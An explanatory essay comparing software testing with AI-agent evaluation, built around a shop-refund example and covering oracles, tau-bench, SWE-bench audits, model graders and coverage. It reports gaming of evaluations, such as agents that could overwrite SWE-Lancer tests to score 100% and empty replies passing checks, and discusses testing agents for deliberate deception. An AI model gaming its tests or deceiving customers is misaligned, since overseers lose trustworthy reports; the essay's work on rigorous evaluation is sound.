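# Testing deterministic, probabilistic and decision-making systems: how software testing compares with agent evaluation

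## What a test is, and three kinds of system to be tested

Software testing means running a program under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Engineers have one set of methods for programs that always give the same output for the same input, and another for distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate over a network and the behaviour depends on timing and on which parts fail. AI agents are a third kind of system. In an agent, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues) picks an action, receives the result and picks again, sometimes dozens of times in one task.

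A test of any of these systems has four parts: a starting state, an input, a run and a verdict. The starting state is everything in place before the test begins that may affect the system's behaviour, such as the contents of a database. A run is one execution of the system, from the starting state until it finishes. The verdict is the judgement of whether the behaviour was correct. Testers call whatever produces the verdict an oracle, which could be a comparison with a known answer or a person reading a log. The system under test is the program, distributed system or agent whose behaviour the tester is checking.

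People who build agents use different words for the same parts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a test a task, each run a trial and the scoring logic a grader. It advises running several trials per task because a model's outputs vary, whereas in ordinary software testing one run decides whether a test passes.

### One refund in three versions

Suppose an online shop refunds the full price of an item that a customer returns within 30 days of delivery, half the price from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that. Three pieces of software might help handle these refunds.

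The simplest system is a function that takes a price and a number of days and returns an amount. For €80 and 45 days, it should return €40. The function is deterministic, meaning the same input and starting state always produce the same behaviour. If it returns €40 once, it will keep doing so until somebody changes the code.

The next system is the database that records the refund. It keeps a copy (a replica) on each of three machines, so that the record survives the loss of one. The first machine might write the refund, copy it to the second and crash before it can confirm. The shop's server, having received no confirmation, waits and then sends the request again to the second machine. If the software there fails to recognise the repeat, it records a second refund and the customer receives €80. This run has the same starting state and input as a thousand runs that went well, and differs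 only in the order of events.

The last version is a support agent that decides whether to grant the refund. It has the shop's written policy and tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and handing a case to a human. A customer writes on day 45 that her parcel arrived broken and that she reported it in the first week. Read literally, the policy entitles her to half her money back. A sensible employee would look for the earlier report before answering, and the agent may or may not.

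*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, has nearly this form. The agent has a policy and tools, and can access the order database only through the tools. A simulated customer opens the conversation, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. Each task also lists the database changes that a correct agent would make. When the conversation ends, the benchmark computes a score from the state of the database and what the agent told the customer.

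| | Refund function | Replicated database | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The code alone | Contents of the three replicas | Order database, policy, tools |
| Input | Price and days | Request to record €40 | The customer's messages |
| Run | One calculation | Messages between machines until the replicas agree | Conversation and tool calls until the agent stops |
| Verdict | The amount is €40 | One refund, the same on every replica | Final state of the database, and perhaps the way the agent got there |

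### The agent loop

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, defines an agent as an entity that uses a language model as its central decision-making component to select and carry out actions toward a goal. It treats the whole implementation as the software: the model, the code that manages its actions, the stored state and the connections to tools. Testing the refund agent therefore means testing all of these together, and changing its tools makes it a different system to test even if the model stays the same.

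Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the loop down formally. At step k the model receives a context C_k, which holds all messages so far. It produces a response G_k, which may contain reasoning, text and calls to tools, and the environment sends back a reply R_k. The next context is the old one with both of these added at the end:

C_(k+1) = C_k ⊕ G_k ⊕ R_k

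where ⊕ stands for joining texts end to end. After K steps the record of the run is

τ = C_1 ⊕ G_1 ⊕ R_1 ⊕ G_2 ⊕ R_2 ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

and this record is the trajectory: the sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in one run. (The formula holds for agents that only ever add to their context. Some agents shorten or summarise it along the way.)

In the refund case, C_1 is the policy and the customer's complaint, G_1 might be a call that looks up the order, and R_1 might be the answer that the order was delivered 45 days ago. G_2 might then be a search for the earlier report, or an immediate payment of €40. The tester can write C_1 in advance but not C_2, because C_2 depends on G_1. From the second step onward, the system under test therefore produces part of its own input.

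The trajectory also matters in deciding whether an agent passes a test. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, and that an agent can misread an instruction in its first step and show no sign of it until much later. If a refund agent pays the right amount without checking who is asking, the database still ends up in the right state, so a test that checks only the database would miss the failure.

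### Where the variation comes from

The database and the agent can both behave differently when a tester repeats the same test. The reasons differ, and so do the remedies.

Scheduling and failures such as crashes and lost messages come from outside the program's own logic. A schedule is the order in which the steps of concurrent threads or machines happen, and the operating system and the network produce a new one in every run. Nobody knows how likely each schedule or failure is. A thousand runs on a quiet laboratory network show how often each occurs there, but the frequencies will be different on the shop's network in the week before Christmas.

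Random numbers that the program draws are easier to reason about, since a programmer chose the distribution. If the shop wants a human to audit one refund in a hundred, the code draws a number between 0 and 1 and checks whether it is below 0.01. Such numbers are usually pseudo-random, meaning that a formula generates the whole sequence from one starting number, the seed. A tester who sets the same seed gets the same sequence. Text generation is similar. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a sampling routine draws one. The probability of each draw is therefore known, but the probability that a long conversation ends in a wrong refund depends on thousands of draws and on the replies in between, so in practice a tester can only estimate it.

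Numerical effects can change a model's output even if the routine always takes the most probable token. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a result, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is handling. Occasionally this changes which of two nearly equally probable tokens ranks first. *ReFold* (2026) reports seven agent configurations, each run twice on the same 50 tasks in this supposedly deterministic mode. The number of solved tasks changed by one to three between runs for six configurations, and from 17 to 25 for the seventh.

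The agent's own choices also contribute to variation, because the agent's loop amplifies small differences. The choices add no randomness of their own, since the same ones follow when the model, the random draws, the arithmetic and the environment's replies are held constant. But one different word in the first step can lead the agent to call a different tool, get back different information and form a different plan. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 trajectories of coding agents and found that runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then follow different strategies.

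An agent can use different strategies on the same task and still get the same result. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents operate a desktop computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cleaned up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet in five separate runs. It took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions, and all five runs got full marks. The two-batch run filled the whole column with one formula, while the seven-batch run entered formulas row after row.

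Programmers' standard way of handling variation in ordinary software is to keep it out of the test. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* describes how they put the varying parts behind an interface and swap in test doubles, stand-ins that always give the same reply. If the refund function needs today's date, for instance, the test gives it a fake clock. This works because the variation is usually peripheral to the logic under test. With a generative model it is central, since the model is the reason for building the application. The distinction is useful, but variation is central to the replicated database too. The replication code exists to cope with bad orderings and crashes, so a test that replaces the three machines with one predictable stand-in cannot check whether it does.

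### Nondeterministic and probabilistic

A system is nondeterministic if it can behave in several ways on the same input from the same starting state. It is probabilistic if each of those behaviours also has a definite probability. People often call language models nondeterministic when they mean probabilistic, and the difference affects what a test can establish.

Nondeterminism in the strict sense does not specify how likely each outcome is. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and a calculus for the derivation of programs*, introduced program constructs for which the initial state need not determine the activity that follows, or even the final state. Such a program is correct only if every possible execution is correct. The natural requirement for the database is that no schedule leads to a double refund, so a single bad run shows that the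 database fails. For the agent's random draws, a natural requirement is a maximum rate, such as fewer than one wrong refund in a thousand, which the agent can meet despite a bad run.

A system can have both properties, and the support agent does once its tools run over a real network. Suppose that when a refund payment goes through but its confirmation times out, the agent pays again with probability 0.2 and otherwise checks the order first. The probability of a double payment is then 0 on a network that never times out and 0.2 on one that always does, so there is no single failure rate to measure. The tester can report either an upper bound of 0.2, which holds whatever the network does, or a rate for an assumed pattern of time-outs. A rate measured in the laboratory is of the second kind, even if nobody wrote the assumption down.

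### Why a repeatable agent would still be hard to test

Agents would be hard to test even without randomness. If the refund agent produced the same trajectory every time it met the same situation, one run per situation would be enough, but the tester would still have to choose which situations to try. Testers faced this problem before agents existed.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 (about 1.8 × 10^16) possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but its users want every one to be right because they don't know which ones they will need. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". *Structured programming*, his shorter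 text from August 1969, explains that there are far too many different inputs for sampling to demonstrate correctness, and the same sentence follows directly.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input can prove a function correct if the set of inputs is finite. With prices up to €10,000 in whole cents and up to a year of days, the refund function has some 366 million inputs, which a computer can work through in minutes, given some independent way to know the right answers. But this proof works only if the function is also deterministic. For the database, the test would have to cover every schedule for every request, and an agent that draws random numbers could fail on its second try at a situation it had handled well on the first.

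Dijkstra concluded that nobody can establish correctness while treating the mechanism as a black box, so one has to use its structure. Testers of ordinary code routinely do this. Anyone who reads the refund function can see that €80.00 and €80.01 on day 45 pass through the same line, so a test of one tells a good deal about the other. The agent has no such line. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, illustrate the problem with two proposals from an imagined planning agent. Each reassigns one military unit, so a tester would put them in the same class and sample one. But the first moves a maintenance unit between support areas, while the second takes away the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack starts. The researchers attribute the difficulty more to the lack of a specification that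 would divide up the input space than to the size of that space. That seems right, since the multiplier also has far more cases than anyone can try, but a tester who can only watch from outside faces both difficulties. There are too many situations to try, and little reason to let one stand for another.

Results from a nearly repeatable agent support this. In *cua-speedrun*, GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 desktop tasks with five different seeds. It completed 42 of them every time and two of them four times out of five, and never completed the other six. The chance of completing a task was 87.2% with one attempt and 88.0% with five, so repetition added little. The six failures were as repeatable as a bug in the refund function, and running the other 44 tasks again would not have revealed them. The coding agents of Bjarnason and colleagues are less steady. But as agents become steadier,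 the question shifts from how often they fail a given task to which tasks they fail.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for checking whether a new version of an agent has become worse, names two assumptions of ordinary testing that agents break: that the same input gives the same output, and that a test simply passes or fails. The first had already failed for distributed databases, and engineers found ways to test those anyway. If it were the only problem, their methods would mostly carry over to agents. Richard and colleagues drew a longer list of eight assumptions from 240 documented testing practices. It includes the assumptions that testers can specify the relevant behaviour and inputs beforehand, that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, that earlier evidence still holds for the current system, and that the behaviour of the parts helps predict the behaviour of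 the whole. They ran no experiments of their own and inferred the strain on these assumptions mainly from the properties of agents and the descriptions of the methods, so the list is better read as a set of hypotheses than as findings.

Those hypotheses can be checked against each job in testing: judging results, choosing inputs, repeating runs, injecting faults and estimating failure rates. For each job, we can ask which methods carry over from the function to the database and from the database to the agent, and which assumption has failed when a method does not carry over.

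## How a tester decides whether a result is correct

The result for an €80 item returned on day 45 is easy to check because the function should return exactly €40. Most results are harder to judge, because the tester doesn't know the right answer or because there are several. In their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the oracle problem. They found that it had received much less attention than the automatic generation of test inputs, which researchers had studied for nearly four decades. A tool that generates a million refund requests is of little use if a person then has to work out the correct refund for each one.

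Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function from the record of a test to true or false. It is partial because it may give no verdict on some records. To describe an oracle's errors, they compare it with a ground truth G that always gives the right answer. An oracle D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. For the record a of any test:

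sound: D(a) ⇒ G(a)

complete: G(a) ⇒ D(a)

An unsound oracle lets faults through, and an incomplete one rejects correct behaviour. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these errors misses and false alarms, and treats an oracle as a tool that helps a tester decide whether a result is correct but is sometimes wrong.

### Four ways to judge a refund

Checking a result against an exact expected value requires the most knowledge. The tester reads the shop's policy and works out that the refund for an €80 item is €80 on day 30, €40 on days 31 and 60, and nothing on day 61. Comparing the function's output with these four values would catch most mistakes at the boundaries. But the tester has to work out every value, and will write down a wrong one if they misread the policy.

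Sometimes nobody can supply the correct value. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote in 1982 about programs that have no practical oracle. Some of them exist to find an answer that nobody has. A less extreme example is a program that totals the shop's refunds over two million orders, since nobody will add them up by hand.

A property that must always hold requires less. Write r(p, d) for the refund on price p after d days. Whatever the right amount is, it can't be negative or exceed the price:

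0 ≤ r(p, d) ≤ p

A computer can check this for all 366 million inputs without the tester working out a single refund. But the check misses many errors, since a function that always returns zero passes it, as does one that pays half on day 20. The weakest property is that the program doesn't crash. Barr and colleagues class this as an implicit oracle because it requires no knowledge of the program's purpose. For the replicated database, testers check properties of the recorded history of requests and replies, for example that each return leads to at most one refund.

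Software can also suggest properties. Daikon, a tool described in Barr and colleagues' survey, runs a program on many inputs and keeps the candidate properties that no run violated. If the program has a bug, some of these properties may describe the buggy behavior, so a person has to separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones. In one study that the survey cites, people misclassified half of the incorrect properties.

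A tester can also compare a program with a second implementation of the same job, without knowing the right answers or any properties they should have. Barr and colleagues call the second program a pseudo-oracle, and running both programs on the same inputs to look for disagreements is known as differential testing. If another programmer writes a refund function from the same policy, a computer can compare the two functions on every input. The comparison would miss an error if both programmers wrongly treated day 60 as too late, because the two versions would agree. The versions might also disagree when both answers are acceptable. For example, half of €80.01 is €40.005, and the policy doesn't specify whether to round up or down.

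An older version of the same program can serve as the second implementation wherever the requirements have stayed the same. If the shop extends full refunds from 30 days to 40, the old function is wrong for days 31 to 40 but remains a good oracle for all other days.

A metamorphic relation is a known link between the outputs of related inputs. The tester doesn't need to know any single output, or to have another program. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes e^x. Whatever it returns for 0.3 and for −0.3, the product of the two should be 1. For the refund function, doubling the price should double the refund (give or take a cent of rounding), and waiting a day longer should never increase it:

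r(2p, d) = 2 · r(p, d)

r(p, d + 1) ≤ r(p, d)

These relations would expose a function that paid more on day 50 than on day 40. But a function that paid 60% instead of half would pass, as would one that moved the first deadline to day 35, because any function that multiplies the price by a percentage that never rises over time satisfies both relations.

Metamorphic relations also work for systems whose output varies from run to run, if the tester compares frequencies instead of single outputs. Barr and colleagues call this statistical metamorphic testing. The refund agent's tester could send polite and angry versions of the same complaint many times each, and check whether how often the agent grants a refund differs between them by more than chance would explain.

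### Checking where the agent ended up

A tester often can't write down a single correct result for an agent, such as the one correct conversation with a customer. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued": the same request may lead to different replies that are all acceptable, and which replies are acceptable can depend on who is asking.

The designers of *τ-bench* got around this by ignoring most of the conversation and writing tasks that allow only one final state of the database. In one retail task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whatever saves her the most money, and she wants to know the savings both ways. The agent may look up anything and phrase its messages as it likes. The score is a product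 of two factors, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that results from returning the bottle and refunding the right credit card. The factor r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". If the instruction left out the payment method, the simulated customer might choose differently each time, and the outcome would not be unique. To remove such ambiguity, the designers ran an agent on each draft, read the trajectory and reworded the instruction until they found no more. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved.

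The designers acknowledge that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for success. An agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's policy and still scores 1. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a final-state check also overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. It reports that in practice most tasks leave the benchmark's additional checks on actions and communication out of the main score.

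A worse fault appears when the right outcome is to change nothing. Some of *τ-bench*'s customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. They make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. The do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% of an agent built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. A tester can easily find this kind of fault by running a do-nothing agent before any real one.

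Zhu and colleagues recommend three precautions for checks of the final state. The list of correct states should include every state a successful agent could reach. For the customer with the broken parcel, paying her in full and handing her case to a human may both be defensible, and a check with a single correct state would fail one of them. The comparison should also cover things the agent had no reason to touch, so that it reveals side effects. Finally, the correct state should be complicated enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by accident.

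They turned these and other precautions into a checklist, applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they judged outcomes. They measured the effects of several flaws. They also measured the effect of another flaw in CVE-Bench, a benchmark they used to show how the checklist helps during development.

| Benchmark | The agent's job | Fault in the check | Effect on scores |
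|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline) | Serve customers | An unchanged database counts as success on impossible requests | 38% for doing nothing |
| KernelBench | Write programs for graphics chips | Random inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout | 31 percentage points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Attack web applications | A command in the database log counts even if it never ran | 32.5% too high |
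| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Operate a browser | Checks look for page elements that the websites have since changed | 28 percentage points too low for one agent |
| SWE-Lancer | Write software | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% without solving a task |

Unlike the other faults, the SWE-Lancer fault lets the system under test change its own oracle. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent without the password could still list the archive's contents and replace a test with one that always passes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that predates agents. In an early experiment on automatic program repair, the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, and the repaired interpreter helped to run the tests used to judge it. The remedy is to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. In the benchmark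 in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, a separate evaluation agent computes every score on data that the tested agent never sees.

### When the check is a set of tests

A coding agent's final state is a changed program, which the benchmark checks with ordinary software tests. The best-studied example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution is then run against tests it hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should now pass, while others check that the rest of the program still works. Audits have found that the tests accept some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones.

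The false alarms come from tests that require more than the task description does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test file imports a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description doesn't mention. One task describes a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three problems. Because OpenAI picked tasks that its model often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.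 Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, although three experts had screened each of them in 2024.

Tests miss wrong solutions when they check too little. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for parts of the code that the existing ones did not reach, then had a model write plausible but wrong solutions to find errors the tests still missed. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously accepted solutions from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and it dropped to fifth place.

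Other estimates look very different. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of accepted solutions were wrong. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites one in which at least one wrong solution was accepted for 77% of the tasks. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of solutions and the second is a share of tasks, where one wrong accepted solution is enough for a task to count. Wu and colleagues, who audited 33 studies of this kind, warn against pooling such rates because the studies differ in which solutions they sample and how they judge them.

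They also warn that additional tests can reject valid alternatives. In one study they cite, 45 of 177 correct solutions differed in their text from the developers' own, and some changed a different part of the program. The 19.78% is therefore the rate at which a stricter oracle rejected solutions that a laxer one had accepted. The true share of wrong solutions is lower if some of the new tests are too narrow, and higher if the new tests still miss faults. If one model writes both a solution and its tests, both may contain the same misreading of the task, as with the two programmers who agree about day 60.

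Faulty tests can also change what a benchmark measures. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter that the description doesn't call for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A model that memorized the original fix during training can pass such a test, but an equally able programmer who has never seen the fix will fail.

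OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken ones.

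### Checking the way the agent got there

A tester can find a missing confirmation only in the trajectory. An assertion over the trajectory is a rule that a program can check against the recorded steps. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox, a benchmark with 1,032 scenarios, has rules for milestones that the agent should reach along the way and for events that must not happen. For the refund agent, a milestone could be looking up the order, and a forbidden event could be making a payment before the customer has confirmed.

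In July 2026, Andrew Donheiser of the software company Red Hat described a simple version for everyday use. The tester writes a file of requests, each with the tools the agent should call and some words the reply should contain. If a request asks for a comparison of two plans' prices, the agent should call the knowledge base and the price list, and if it just says "Hello", the agent should call no tools. Because the agent's behavior varies between runs, the test sends each request eight times and passes if the agent picks the right tools often enough, say in 85% of the runs. Donheiser advises checking both the agent's words and its tool calls, since an agent can write that it won't do something and then do it.

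These checks are easy to run and repeatable, but they catch only the failures somebody anticipated. Donheiser lists poor reasoning, unmet goals and endless loops among those they miss. Comparing the set of tools also ignores the sequence of calls, so a refund agent would pass even if it paid the refund before looking up the order. A list of expected tools can cause false alarms too. An agent that finds the delivery date in the customer's message history instead of the order record would fail the check, though it may have done nothing wrong.

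Rules about what must never happen seem safer than a script of what should happen, because they let the agent choose its own approach. Such rules are properties, like 0 ≤ r(p, d) ≤ p, but they apply to a sequence of steps. Huo and colleagues consider it an open problem to say in general what makes a trajectory acceptable. They also observe that developers often read trajectories when debugging but rarely turn what they find into automated checks.

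### Grading by a language model

Some requirements are hard to test with either kind of check. For example, it is hard to write a rule about strings and tool calls that determines whether the agent explained the half refund clearly or took the customer's earlier report seriously. Testers increasingly give such questions to a language model, along with the trajectory and a rubric (a written list of criteria). The criteria for the broken parcel might include whether the agent searched for the earlier report, described the policy correctly and gave a reason for its decision.

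A model grader may give different verdicts on the same trajectory. Barr and colleagues' definitions of an oracle cover such graders and give a condition under which repetition helps. If the chance of a right verdict on a given trajectory exceeds one half by a definite margin, the tester can become as confident as needed by repeating the grading and taking the majority verdict. With an 80% chance each time and independent errors, the majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. The condition must hold for each trajectory separately, so repetition doesn't help if a grader is right on 80% of trajectories but always misjudges the other 20%.

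Graders make systematic errors of this kind. WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate websites, includes tasks where the agent should reply that there is no answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark's model grader accepts an empty reply on these tasks, so an agent that does nothing passes them. This error and a string comparison that ignored irrelevant extra text together inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. The benchmark's designers had not measured the grader's accuracy or consistency. Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring both in a pilot study, measuring the grader's agreement with human graders, and designing it to withstand agents that try to trick it.

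How well a model judges also depends on what it can look at. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) used a model as an oracle for bugs in LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three libraries for building agents. An error message from such a library may mean that the library has a bug or that the caller misused it. When the model could read the documentation and source code and run small experiments, 91.17% of the bugs it reported were real, compared with 29.27% for the best method that judged from a fixed set of information. These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many real bugs the model missed. They also concern ordinary code, not an agent's conduct, but the same approach might help a grader that can query the order database instead of relying on the agent's account.

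In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, both models and people made a hard judgement about whether benchmark tasks were broken. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Model-based investigators then examined each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The models and the researcher marked 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers marked 249. Where the models had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The largest gap was over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the models chose it in 4.1%.

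This agreement is fairly good, but it is limited evidence. The engineers could consult the models' analysis after forming their own view, and neither group closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the comparison can't reveal faults that the filter missed. Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. The experts who screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 let through dozens of tasks that other experts later rejected, so a grader that agreed perfectly with the first group would have repeated their mistakes.

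### From judging a result to judging a trait

Zhu and colleagues describe a rigorous benchmark as one that meets two conditions. The agent passes if and only if it did the task, and it can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The do-nothing agent violates the second condition, because it "succeeds" without being able to read the ticketing rules. Tests of a trait such as honesty depend much more on this second condition.

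Suppose the refund agent tells a customer on day 45 that she can't have any money back. The statement is false and the result is wrong, as any of the checks above could show. Whether the agent was dishonest depends on what it understood of the policy and why it wrote what it did, and a database doesn't record either.

One argument for why this is so difficult starts from the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to keep an outcome where it should be, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The theorem is supposed to show that a regulator can do this well only if it is a model of what it regulates. The argument treats an evaluator as a regulator because it has to produce "pass" when the agent and its environment together have the desired property, and "fail" otherwise. A more complex property therefore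 needs a more complex evaluator. Coding benchmarks already contain working copies of real software projects, and tests of physical tasks need a simulated world. If the property belongs to the agent itself, the evaluator has to contain a model of the agent, with assumptions about how it stores beliefs and turns them into actions. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rests on one simple assumption of this kind, that a model that has absorbed a false belief will state it when asked a leading question.

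The theorem gives this argument less support than its slogan suggests. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that it is disputed whether the 1970 paper shows what it claims. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth (2023) points out that a regulator can satisfy the original theorem without reconstructing the system's state internally. He shows that it must reconstruct the state if, roughly, it has to pass what it observes through a narrow channel, but his result covers only regulators that are optimal and as simple as possible. A grader can be useful without being optimal if the tester knows how often it errs. Judging a result also doesn't require a model of the system that produced it. For example, the rule that a refund can't exceed the price works for any refund function, however it was written. For traits, though, the argument's conclusion is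 plausible even without the theorem, because the same false statement can come from a misreading, an intention to deceive, or a guess that the situation is a test in which the agent is supposed to lie.

One reply to this argument is that scientists in every field have to measure things they can't observe directly, and that the solution is to measure simple things and validate the measurements extensively. Psychologists who want to know whether people in an experiment mean to deceive add a condition in which lying brings no benefit, check that the participants understood the situation, and repeat the study in other settings. Testers can do the same with agents, and more cheaply. They can vary the prompt and the setting to see whether the results agree, check whether the model understands that its behaviour is deceptive, and change the incentives in ways that should matter only to an agent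 that deceives on purpose. On this view, many of these tests will still turn out not to be robust, and testers will then have to weaken their claims, but tests of ability should do better because many skills are easy to verify.

The reply seems right about method, but it still needs a model of the agent, because it assumes that a deceiver will lie less when lying brings no benefit. That assumption is small and testable, so it is much easier to defend than a full account of the agent's beliefs. It also has the form of a metamorphic relation. The tester doesn't know how often the agent should make false statements under any one set of instructions, but does know how the rate should change between sets if the agent is deceiving on purpose.

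For the refund agent, the tester could run the day-45 conversation many times with an instruction saying that the shop rewards low refund totals, and as many times without it. In separate runs, the tester could ask the agent what the policy grants on day 45. If the agent answers this question correctly and misleads customers only when the instruction is present, deception becomes the more likely explanation. If it gives the wrong answer in all the runs, it has probably misread the policy. If the pattern changes whenever the tester rewords the instruction, the results support only the claim that this agent sometimes misstates the policy to customers.

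## How test inputs are chosen, and when there are enough

A tester who can judge any refund still has to decide which refunds to try. The refund function is just small enough to test on every input. But if customers can return two items together, each with its own price and delivery date, the 366 million possible inputs become 366 million squared, or about 1.3 × 10^17. That is more than the number of multiplications that Dijkstra ruled out as too many to test. Testers then have to pick a tiny fraction of the inputs, and they want some reason to believe that it is enough. They usually rely on coverage, a measure of how much of the system the tests have exercised.

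### Classes, boundaries and branches

The simplest method is to divide the inputs into classes whose members the program should treat alike, and to try one or two from each. The refund policy gives three classes (full refund, half refund and none), which days 10, 45 and 90 could represent. Programmers often get the edges of a class wrong, for instance by writing "less than 30" when the policy includes day 30. Testers therefore try the values on both sides of each edge, which here are days 30, 31, 60 and 61. They also try inputs that should never occur, such as a return one day before delivery.

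These classes come from the policy, and the code may contain distinctions that the policy doesn't. Suppose a programmer has added a special case for prices above €5,000. A tester who works from the policy has no reason to try such a price, and won't notice if the special case is wrong. A coverage tool records which parts of the program ran during the tests, so it would show that the special case never ran. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests ran, and branch coverage is the share of branches (the two ways out of each yes-or-no decision) that they took.

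The developers of SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside most phones and web browsers, explain the difference with one line of C code:

`if( a>b && c!=25 ){ d++; }`

In a program that increases d only if a is greater than b and c is not 25, one test is enough for statement coverage if the whole conditional counts as one statement, even if a is smaller than b and d never changes. Branch coverage takes three tests: one where a is not greater than b, one where a is greater than b but c equals 25, and one where both conditions hold and d increases.

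SQLite shows how extensively developers can test a deterministic program. For version 3.42.0, released in May 2023, its developers counted about 155,800 lines of program code and 92 million lines of tests, 590 times as many. Their account of the tests, last updated in April 2026, lists four main sets.

| Test set | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| TCL tests | Main tests during development | 51,445 test cases, many of which run with several parameters |
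| TH3 | Covers every branch of the core code | 50,362 test cases, which expand to 248.5 million tests before a release |
| SQL Logic Test | Compares answers with those of four other database engines | 7.2 million queries |
| dbsqlfuzz | Makes random changes to queries and database files | About 500 million cases a day |

(The developers also give a figure of one billion for the last row, but the smaller one fits the 16 processor cores and 400 cases a second per core that they report.)

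TH3 reaches 100% branch coverage of SQLite's core, though not of extensions such as text search. It also reaches 100% on a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself.

Full branch coverage can still leave the edges untested. Days 10, 45 and 90 together take every branch of the refund function, but all three tests pass even if the programmer mistakenly wrote "less than 30". SQLite's developers address this by adding 1,184 markers to the code, each with a condition that must be true in one test and false in another. For example, next to a comparison of a and b, they can require a test where the two are equal and one where a is larger by exactly one.

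### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing checks whether the tests would detect a fault. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as turning "30 or less" into "less than 30", and runs the tests on the changed version, called a mutant. A test kills the mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. This mutant survives the tests on days 10, 45 and 90, but a test on day 30 kills it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

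SQLite's developers do this with the compiled program, using a script that changes one branch instruction at a time so that the program either always jumps there or never does. Some of these mutants are impossible to kill. For example, one piece of code sorts table names into groups so that the engine can find them faster, and a mutant that puts every name in the same group is slower but gives the same answers. The developers mark such places by hand so that the script skips them. A mutation score below 100% may therefore reflect harmless mutants as well as weak tests, and a person has to check which it is.

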